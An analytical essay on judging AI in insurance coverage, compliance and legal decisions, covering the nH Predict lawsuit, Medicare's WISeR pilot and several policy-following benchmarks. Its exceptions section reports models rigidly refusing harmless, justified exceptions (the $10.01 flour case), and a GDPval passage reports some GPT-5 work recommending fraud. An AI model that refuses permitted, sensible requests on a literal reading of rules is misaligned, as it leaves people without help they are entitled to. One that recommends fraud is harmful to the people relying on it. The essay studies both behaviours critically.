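Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans who are over 65 or disabled, covers rehabilitation in a nursing facility after an injury such as a broken leg. About half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits.

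The insurer checks that the policy covers this kind of care and then applies criteria for medical necessity. For a stay in a nursing facility, Medicare law requires that the patient need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day, and that "as a practical matter" only a facility can provide it. A reviewer compares the patient's file with these criteria. If the therapist's notes are missing, the reviewer may reasonably deny the request even though the patient qualifies.

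Insurers make many of these decisions before treatment, through prior authorization. They make others during a stay, when they decide whether to keep paying. If the insurer stops paying, the patient can appeal to an independent review organisation, ask it to reconsider, and then go to an administrative law judge and finally the Medicare Appeals Council.

Matching the wording is a legitimate part of this job. Customers pay for particular terms, and a reviewer who makes exceptions for the most persuasive patients is unfair to the others. But some of the wording requires judgment. For example, two patients with the same fracture can differ "as a practical matter" if one lives alone on the third floor.

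### Scoring a model against past decisions

A test of AI on insurance claims can grade answers against the policy text or against a human adjuster's decisions. The policy text works well when it settles the claim, provided the testers use the customer's own policy and not a standard form. Past decisions also cover claims the text doesn't settle, but a model graded against them gets credit for repeating the insurer's mistakes.

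A high rate of agreement with insurers' decisions may be weak evidence of competence. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers approved about 92% of the requests in full, so a program that approved every request without reading it would have agreed with them about 92% of the time.

A model that copied every decision would repeat all 4.1 million full or partial denials, including about 380,000 that insurers later reversed, at least in part, when patients or their doctors appealed. Those reversed denials are only 0.7% of all requests, so even if the testers corrected the answer key for every successful appeal, the model would get all of them wrong and still score 99.3%. Reporting the scores for approvals and denials separately would help, but it would not reveal mistakes that nobody appealed.

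Underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price) has the same problem. A model that agrees with the underwriting manual or the underwriter who handled the file may be repeating a bad price.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about AI and coverage concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The tool is a statistical predictor, not a language model. It estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of about six million earlier patients.

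Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing facility after less than three weeks of coverage, although his physical therapist still noted weakness. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

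The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors' judgment. They also allege that managers set a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two levels of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. The company says the tool is meant to help staff and families plan the patient's discharge.

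However, UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators also use the tool to help decide when to review a stay, though it says they have the final say over the schedule. The tool could therefore influence denials even if it doesn't decide them. A patient predicted to stay two weeks may be reviewed sooner than one predicted to stay four, and payment can stop at each review.

The alleged 1% target would also make the tool's accuracy almost impossible to judge. If staff ended payment on the predicted discharge date, many patients would leave at about that time, and the predictions would look accurate whether or not those patients were ready to go home. Even without a target, the length of earlier patients' stays partly reflects what their insurers were willing to pay for, so predictions based on those stays don't necessarily show how long a patient needs to stay.

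### What the court will decide

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

A March order from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the design, purpose and use of the nH Predict tool, and about how the company evaluated and paid the staff involved. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code. The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage.

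The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. naviHealth brought its own reviewers and procedures along with the tool, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the tool.

The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial around December 2027, according to *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026).

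A win for either side would not establish whether the denials were medically right. If a physician personally reviewed a file and wrongly denied the claim, UnitedHealth would still have kept its promise about who decides. A physician's signature also doesn't guarantee much thought. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), by a critic of the industry, describes a separate suit against another insurer, Cigna, whose doctors allegedly denied claims in batches at a rate of about one per second.

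### Where the 90% error rate comes from

The plaintiffs say nH Predict has a 90% error rate because they allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. By these figures, known reversals make up about 0.18% of all denials (0.9 × 0.2%), and nobody re-examined the 99.8% that patients did not appeal.

Both inputs are weak. The plaintiffs state the 90% "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but have not yet proved it. The 0.2% comes from a KFF study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. KFF's 2024 data on Medicare Advantage are much better and show far more appeals.

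| Share of denials | Lawsuit's figures | Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| Appealed and reversed, fully or partly | 0.18% | 9.3% |
| Appealed and upheld | 0.02% | 2.2% |
| Never appealed | 99.8% | 88.5% |

The appeals data alone show only that between 9.3% and 97.8% of all denials in 2024 deserved reversal. The share is 9.3% if every unappealed denial would have survived an appeal, and 97.8% if none would have.

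People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the reversal rate if every denial were appealed would probably be well below the 80.7% seen among actual appeals. However, between 2019 and 2024 the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, and insurers still reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials every year. This suggests the difference may not be large, because the rate should have fallen if the additional appeals had been much weaker, unless the denials were also getting worse.

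A reversal on appeal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document. A model that denied the incomplete request would have read the file correctly, although a good reviewer might have called the doctor to ask for the missing document.

Reversal rates also depend on who checks the appeal. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three where an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds. Federal inspectors have suggested that this prompts insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal. A high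 reversal rate may therefore partly reflect a better appeals process, and an insurer could make its rate look better by refusing to admit mistakes.

The drop from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 is not good evidence of better decisions. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. The same differences make it hard to tell whether denials really rose from 7.7% to 12%.

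None of these figures measures AI's error rate. Insurers do not report which denials involved an algorithm, so researchers cannot compare decisions made with and without one. The KFF data also concern prior authorization, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying in the middle of a stay.

### Denials that survived an appeal

A denial upheld on appeal may still be wrong, as the plaintiffs' histories show. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, Carol Clemens could not walk without help or eat solid food when UnitedHealth stopped paying for her rehabilitation. A reviewer rejected her appeal within a day or so. She went home, fell three days later, and was soon in hospital with bleeding around the brain. Frank Perry lost two appeals, went home and fell the next day, then fell repeatedly over the following months.

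These are the plaintiffs' accounts, and their lawyers had every reason to choose the worst cases. Frail people also fall in nursing facilities. But if the accounts are accurate, the reviewers may have applied the criteria correctly and still sent home someone who was not safe there. An appeal usually checks a decision against the same written rules the first reviewer used, so its result reflects how those rules were read more than what happened to the patient.

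Glennette Kell's case shows how narrow coverage criteria can be. On 27 September 2023 a reviewer found that ending her nursing care was inappropriate. On 10 October the reviewer's organisation upheld a new denial, although she still could not walk and had pins holding her leg in place. The criteria require a daily need for *skilled* care, so a patient who is unable to manage at home can still not qualify.

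### WISeR brings prior approval to traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior approval. In January 2026 it began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need prior approval for services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as epidural steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests, and the government encourages them to use AI.

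The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, Hanson describes two safeguards against needless denials. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The second safeguard works only when patients appeal. In traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programs, people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. At the same rates, a WISeR company would lose its payment on fewer than two denials in 100. Its pay also falls if it scores poorly on quality measures, which may be a stronger incentive.

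Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises a comparison of the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in those states received 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) reports that use of services outside the programme did not change significantly. The data also included patients who were not in Medicare. If their care stayed the same, the fall among patients subject to the new rules was larger than these averages.

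Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center think the pilot could save Medicare money. That would be a benefit if the missing treatments were useless, and the government did choose services with a reputation for overuse. But Hannah Neprash, who led the study, says researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

Some of the early decline may have come from administrative failure rather than judgments about patients. In February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when its agreement allowed three. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters, and Ohio's online portal was a month late. Hospitals in Washington reported waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures they had previously completed in about two. The decline was largest in the first three months and then shrank, which fits this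 explanation, although doctors may also have learned how to get requests approved.

Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, reports that government records also contain complaints of patient harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group where Cohen works, sued to obtain the records. Complaints can show that harm is possible but not how common it is. The contractors blamed most of their problems on a rushed start, and the published letters do not show how much of the reviewing AI did. So far, WISeR provides evidence about adding a layer of approval, but only weak evidence about the quality of an AI's decisions.

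### Tests that could catch a wrong denial

Independent review of randomly chosen denials would remove the main weakness of appeals data. Outside physicians would examine each case without knowing what the AI or the insurer had decided, and could ask for missing documents. A random sample of 400 denials would estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points, which is much narrower than the range from 9.3% to 97.8%. Two physicians should judge each case, because Penda's reviewers often disagreed. They should also review some approvals, since an insurer could avoid wrongful denials by approving every claim.

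The reviewers would need to record separately whether the decision matched the policy and whether the patient needed the care. If a model's decisions usually matched the policy but often didn't match what patients needed, the model would be accurately applying a bad policy. The remedy might then be to change the policy rather than the model.

Patients' later health is a better check on whether they needed the care. Researchers could follow patients after a denial and count falls, return visits to hospital and deaths. Comparing them directly with approved patients would mislead, because the two groups differ in how ill they are. But some reviewers are stricter than others, and if cases are assigned more or less at random, researchers can compare the patients of strict and lenient reviewers. They could also compare states with and without the WISeR programme, provided they track patients' health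 as well as the number of procedures.

The natural way to judge underwriting is by loss experience, the claims an insurer eventually pays on the policies it sold. If the policies a model prices earn $1 million in premiums and lead to $600,000 in claims, the loss ratio is 60%. A human underwriter with similar customers and a 70% ratio chose or priced them less well, unless the difference is luck. A single $300,000 fire would raise the model's ratio to 90%, so a fair comparison needs many policies and often several years.

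Loss experience, like appeals, leaves some mistakes undetected. An insurer never learns what claims a rejected applicant would have made, so a model that turns away good customers can still have an excellent loss ratio. To find those mistakes, the insurer would have to accept a random sample of the applicants the model would reject. The insurer also can't use loss ratios to judge how well a model handles claims, because refusing to pay valid claims would improve the ratio.

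## Company policies and justified exceptions

Compliance officers keep a company's staff within the law and the company's own policies. A violation they prevent leaves no record, so they get much less feedback than health insurers, who hear from some of the patients they wrongly turn down. If an officer blocks a payment that looks like a bribe, nobody finds out whether it was one. If the officer approves it and no scandal follows, the payment may have been innocent, or the bribe may have gone unnoticed. Testers therefore have few outcomes to grade an AI's compliance decisions against, and mostly grade them against the policy or experts' reading of it.

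### What compliance work consists of

Much of the job is applying clear rules. If a company bans gifts worth more than $100, an employee can't accept a $300 watch. In other cases, it is hard to tell what a rule's wording covers. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* mentions a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Occasionally a rule clearly applies but following it would be a mistake, and someone has to decide whether to make an exception.

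No policy can list all its exceptions in advance. A situation may be left out because nobody thought of it or because one side had a reason not to raise it. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) gives the example of an athlete who doesn't ask for an injury clause because asking might reveal an old injury. An employee who runs into such a gap has to use common sense, and the study tests whether an AI can do the same.

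### Flour for $10.01

The researchers gave people and models ten short scenarios, each with a policy and a reason to break it. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs $10.01. Of the people, 92.3% said they would buy it. Over thousands of repetitions, the models almost always refused, typically because the friend's instruction was explicit.

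Each scenario had six versions, which differed in how badly the exception would break the policy or how good the reason for it was. Each of the 303 participants, all in the United States, judged one randomly chosen version of every scenario, so about 50 people judged each version.

| Situation | People who would make the exception |
|---|---|
| Flour costs one cent more than the friend's limit | 92.3% |
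| A driver at a red light sees that someone has fainted up ahead | 83.3% |
| A family's monthly income is $1 over the limit for immediate food stamps | 79.1% |
| A customer lives 0.01 miles outside a pizza chain's delivery area | 59.6% |
| A customer lives 15 miles outside it | 9.4% |

People were stricter about larger violations, but the OpenAI and Meta models in the first version of the study refused nearly everything, however small the violation. The researchers later added models from Google and Anthropic, and found Google's more flexible than OpenAI's. Even so, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had refusal rates that differed from people's by an average of 37 percentage points.

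If the testers had graded answers by the written limit, the models would have scored close to 100% on the $10.01 flour and the people about 8%. This reversal is what we would expect if following written protocols makes AI look more competent than it is. But the newest models in the study date from mid-2025. Later reasoning models overcame a similar rigidity on medical questions where the usual answer is wrong, so current models may also be more willing to make justified exceptions to company policies.

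### Were the people right?

Few people would dispute that an exception is justified in the flour scenario, but the other scenarios are less clear. A welfare counsellor may have no authority to waive an income limit, even by a dollar. In the pizza delivery scenario, only a narrow majority (60% of about 50 people) favored an exception, so a model that refuses hasn't obviously made a mistake.

The participants also had nothing at stake, whereas an employee who breaks store policy can lose their job. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow policy more closely than the laypeople they recruited.

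Another limitation is that everyone had to answer yes or no. A sensible person would probably text the friend when shopping, or ask a manager at work. In one of its refusals, GPT-4o proposed telling the friend about the price, which is a good answer if the friend replies before the shop closes.

The number of similar decisions matters too. Ju says in MIT Sloan's *4 new studies about agentic AI* that paying an extra cent makes sense for a friend's cake, but not necessarily for every item in a Walmart bulk order. A company's AI agent is usually closer to the Walmart case. One lenient employee costs the company a few refunds, but a lenient model may make the same exception for every customer who asks, effectively changing the company's policy.

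### Training a model to bend

The researchers first tried to change the models' behaviour through the prompt. Making GPT-4o mini reason step by step only reduced its average distance from people's refusal rates from 45.3 to 40.6 points. When told to use a particular ethical theory, GPT-4o mostly gave new justifications for the same refusal. Using consequentialism, for example, it argued that spending the extra cent could upset the friend.

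Further training on people's answers worked much better. The table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between each model's refusal rates and people's.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Their answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The explanations were short, such as "It's the spirit of the request, not the letter". GPT-4o learned more from 50 of them than from 303 answers without explanations. Gemini did slightly better without explanations, so the study's early conclusion that they were critical holds for GPT-4o but not for Gemini. The GPT-4o results also cover fewer scenarios because OpenAI's automated checks rejected the training data for the rest, including the one about running a red light.

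The last row matters most to a company, because it can't train a model on exceptions nobody has thought of yet. A model trained on one scenario, such as the flour, came much closer to people's answers on the other nine. The match got worse when the researchers shuffled the versions of each scenario and compared the model's answers on mild violations with people's answers on severe ones, so the model had not simply learned to say yes more often.

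However, the distance measure shows how closely a model reproduces people's disagreements, which is different from whether it makes good exceptions. In the case of the nearby pizza customer, people's refusal rate was 40%, so a model that always delivers agrees with the majority but is still 40 points away. To reach zero, it would have to refuse 40% of the time at random, which no company wants.

### An airline ticket with two right answers

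Most tests of AI agents in customer service give no credit for exceptions. In *τ-bench* (2024), a model works as an agent for an online shop or an airline. It reads the company's policy, talks to a customer played by another model, and changes records in a database. In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook.

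The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and according to *MUA-RL* (2025), its designers wrote each one to have a single correct outcome under the policy. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains that an agent that breaks any rule scores zero, even if it does what the customer wanted. A successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom support. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes its tasks as a mix of requests the agent must refuse and requests it must carry out correctly, so an agent can't do well by refusing every request.

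One of DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' scenarios is nearly identical to the airline task. A customer with a saver fare, which the airline doesn't let people change, wants to fly home early to say goodbye to their father. People refused least often when the father was going into a hospice. An agent that changed the ticket would match human judgment in that study but score zero on τ-bench. Neither answer key is wrong, because an airline may want its agents to be kind or predictable. A high score on either test is useful only to an airline that wants the same thing as the testers.

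The benchmark also shows that models don't follow rules perfectly. In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these scores are a poor guide to current ones, but GPT-4o is also one of the models that refused to buy the flour. It was inflexible when the prompt put the rule and the violation side by side, but unreliable when it had to apply a long policy throughout a conversation. Some of its failures on the benchmark may have come from other mistakes, such as misreading what the customer wanted. Still, the contrast resembles the cancer results, where models knew the guidelines but often failed to apply them unprompted.

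### Agreeing with lawyers about the EU AI Act

τ-bench mainly tests whether an agent applies clear rules. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, tested the harder task of deciding whether a vague rule covers a case. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that scores people's credit, to meet standards on matters like risk management and human oversight. The researchers had an LLM write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented systems, with instructions to build violations into about two-thirds of them. Three legally trained reviewers then rated each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant), and the middle rating became the answer key.

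Ten models rated the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the key most closely, with a kappa of 0.863 out of 1. GPT-5 was second at 0.849, and o3 mini was last at 0.624. Gemini was within one point of the key on all but seven excerpts. o3 mini was too lenient, and its ratings were higher than the key's for 54% of the excerpts.

The best of these scores are impressive, considering that the reviewers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.651 on a related scale, and one reviewer was consistently harsh while another was consistently generous. However, the models were compared with the middle of three ratings, which is steadier than any single rating and so easier to match. The scores therefore don't show that the models agree with lawyers better than lawyers agree with each other.

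The middle rating can also hide a serious disagreement. For one credit-scoring system, the reviewers gave 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 1 would be four points off, although one of the three experts gave the same rating. In a real company, that split would be a reason to investigate the system further. The reviewers could also all have been wrong, and since the systems are fictional, nobody can check whether they would have harmed anyone.

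### Judges who follow the law about half the time

Judges also have to choose between a rule and the apparent merits of a case. Legal scholars call judges formalists if they apply the law whatever the result, and realists if they let fairness, policy or sympathy affect the decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. A lower court had convicted a military chief of aiding war crimes by supplying the army that committed them. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversing it. The researchers also varied whether the defendant expressed regret or publicly ridiculed the tribunal, which had no bearing on his guilt.

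The judges tended to give the precedent little weight and to favour the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had in the same experiment. In a lecture in April 2026, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" and suggested that GPT-4o's apparent strength may be a weakness.

It's a fair question, but this case is a poor argument for experience. Regret may justify a lighter sentence, but it doesn't justify finding that someone's actions weren't a crime.

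*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated the exercise with a more ordinary dispute, using an experiment by Klerman and Spamann on 61 federal judges. A passenger had suffered $750,000 in pain and other non-financial harm in a car accident. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska doesn't, so $500,000 depended on which state's law applied. Some participants played a judge in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others played a judge in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to mean the state where both people lived.

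GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Posner and Saran warn against treating every departure by the judges as an error. South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, and legal realists argue that judges who depart from the formal law for good reasons help the law develop and keep the public's trust. But discretion doesn't explain the departures in Wyoming, where the rule leaves little to interpret. The realist defence would be more convincing if the judges had tended to favour the more deserving party, as judges who bent the law for the sake of justice presumably would. They showed no such tendency. They had 50 minutes to decide an invented case, and many may simply have made mistakes.

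GPT-5's perfect score in this experiment is valuable because the model found the right rule among briefs, statutes and past cases, and applied it more reliably than experienced judges did. But the experiment scored answers against the formal law, so a model couldn't get credit for recognising a case that called for departing from it.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested that ability more directly by comparing three models from 2024 and 2025 with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People weighed the law against fairness. The models largely ignored justice when told to apply the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties made them a little less rigid. The models could evidently set a rule aside, but they did not weigh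 it against the reasons for breaking it, as a justified exception requires.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, but their effect is obvious.

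The broken leg example, often used to defend human judgment, sets a demanding standard for overruling a formula, because the broken leg is certain and plainly changes the answer. Most reasons for overruling a formula are weaker, but a weak reason can feel just as convincing to the person who has it.

Research on prediction suggests that experts should be modest about their own judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those of a formula or other fixed procedure. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) reports that the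 mechanical method almost always did at least as well as the expert in 136 such studies.

This is the best evidence that sticking to a procedure can be a form of competence. It applies only in part to company policies, because people usually fit prediction formulas to the outcomes of past cases. Nobody set the $10 flour limit that way, and many corporate rules exist because a lawyer worried about a lawsuit. A rule that someone has tested against results deserves more deference than an untested one, even if an AI follows both equally well.

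### When people override

In bail decisions, American judges often see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide whether to release a defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic recommendations and human discretion* (2025), found that about 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Reviewers in the Kenyan clinic trial likewise seldom thought officers' responses to red alerts were justified.

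So some exceptions are justified, and a minority of people are good at making them. This weakens the case for training AI on ordinary people's flexibility, because a model that copies the average person may pick up more bad overrides than good ones. It would make more sense to train on the decisions of people whose overrides have turned out well, where an employer has the records to identify them.

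### Counting both kinds of mistake

A test of how an agent handles exceptions must count both the justified exceptions it misses and the times it breaks a rule needlessly. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 customer requests, 50 deserve an exception. An agent that never makes exceptions misses all 50. A second agent recognises 80% of them and misses only 10, but it also breaks the rule in 6% of the ordinary cases, which adds 57 needless exceptions.

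| Agent | Exceptions missed (of 50) | Needless departures (of 950) | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bends | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Flexible | 10 | 57 | 67 |

The flexible agent would score 80% and the rigid one zero on a test made up only of exceptions, compared with 94% and 100% on a test with none. On the full set, the rigid agent makes fewer mistakes, but the flexible one does less harm if a missed exception is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a needless departure (57 ÷ 40). A missed exception is certainly that much worse when someone has fainted on the pavement, but it may not be when a pizza is late.

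Most existing tests cover either cases where an agent should follow the usual rule or cases where it should depart from it, but not both. τ-bench penalises every departure from the policy and includes no case where an agent should make an exception. In the medical questions built around a misleading clue, the usual response is always wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues come closest to covering both, with scenarios that range from flour at $10.01 to flour at $25, and from an executive's child requesting an after-hours call to a telemarketer requesting one.

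Their design lacks a good answer key. Testers need to settle which cases are real exceptions before they grade anyone, as with lung cancer patients whom no guideline fits. The people who wrote the policy could list in advance the exceptions they would approve, and the people it affects could say afterwards whether they were glad of the decision. The agent should also be able to ask a manager, but lose some time by doing so, so that it can't score well by referring every request upwards.

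A test of whether an agent makes justified exceptions should include some customers who lie. An airline can't easily check whether a caller's father is dying, and more callers will use that story once word gets around that it works. If every customer in the test is honest, an agent that changes the ticket every time would do very well.

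## Do AI systems score higher in rule-bound occupations?

If written rules make AI look more competent than it is, AI should score highest in the occupations that have the most rules. Checking this requires a test that evaluates many occupations in the same way. The broadest such test is OpenAI's GDPval.

### How GDPval compares 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. OpenAI lists compliance officers, registered nurses, lawyers, accountants and social workers among them.

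Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. To grade a model, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the model's work against the human expert's without being told which is which. The grade therefore depends on that professional's preference, although they may well have a written rule in mind.

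The published results come from 220 of the tasks. Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

### Compliance officers, nurses and sales staff

The sector results give little support to the prediction that AI systems score higher in rule-bound occupations. The strongest models came closest to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale. Government seems to fit the prediction because GDPval puts compliance officers there, but the sector also includes recreation workers and social workers. The retail and wholesale professionals described tasks such as revenue forecasts and competitive analysis, which have few written rules. Health care and finance are far more regulated, yet Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* does not list them among Claude's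 strongest sectors.

Results for single occupations are too uncertain to settle the question. Patwardhan and colleagues found that some occupations had low win rates for every model and others were near parity, but each occupation had only five tasks. Every model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, so each model had 45 comparisons per occupation. If all 45 were independent, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. But the nine comparisons on each task share the same request, so the real margin could be as wide as 44 points. Compliance officers' tasks could appear 20 points easier for AI than nurses' tasks by chance alone.

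The way testers count ties could even reverse the order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that GDPval's public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties. When a rule fixes the answer, two competent deliverables will often look alike, so rule-bound jobs may produce more ties. These invented figures show the effect:

| Occupation | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins plus ties |
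|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-bound | 20% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Less codified | 45% | 10% | 45% | 55% |

The model wins exactly as often as it loses in both jobs, but it looks much better at the rule-bound job than at the other if ties count as successes, and much worse if they don't.

### Slides, short tasks and missing patients

Occupations also differ in ways unrelated to rules, such as the kind of file workers produce. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1 a win rate of 14% on plain text and 48% on PowerPoint slides. If compliance officers mostly write memos and sales managers mostly make slides, the sales managers' work will look easier for AI. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than tasks in other formats, so the format may not be the cause of the difference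 in win rates.

Graders' taste also affects scores. Claude came first overall and did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, mostly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by five points. Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, which favours occupations with short tasks.

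The choice of tasks probably distorts the comparison most. GDPval leaves out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, confidential personal data or communication between people. For a nurse, that excludes most patient contact and leaves the document work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, describe the tasks as well-defined and relatively self-contained, and conclude that high scores would not mean AI could do a digital job from end to end.

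This selection removes much of the judgment from every occupation, which makes it hard to see whether AI does worse where judgment matters more. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Newer models still have some trouble with this. Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that supplies AI training data, lists scores for a test of whether agents notice missing information and ask about it. The top score is 79.7, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3.

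A win rate also counts all losses equally, but in a regulated business it matters a lot how bad a mistake is. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3% of the losses as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so up to about 2% of all its deliverables could have done serious damage. No one reviewed the human deliverables this way, so it is unclear whether professionals make such mistakes less often.

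### Law, finance and a condo sale

Law and finance have many written rules, but models score well below perfect in both. *PRBench* (2025) has more than 1,100 tasks written by experts in the two fields and over 19,000 grading criteria. That is about 17 criteria per task, far more than on HealthBench Professional, so one unexpected omission lowers the score much less. Scale Labs lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 as the best model in both fields, with 59.5 in finance and 61.6 in law.

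The models tested in 2025 had substantial gaps on criteria for process transparency (showing how they reached a conclusion) and for the diligence each field expects. They often reached conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. A multiple-choice exam would not reveal this fault, which is serious in regulated work because a supervisor or auditor has to be able to retrace the steps.

A score of 60 doesn't show that the models are worse than lawyers or bankers. Physicians earned less than half the points on HealthBench Professional, and lawyers and bankers might do no better than the models on PRBench.

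A model can apply a tax rule correctly and still give poor advice. In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told her that both dates qualify, but didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through or ran late.

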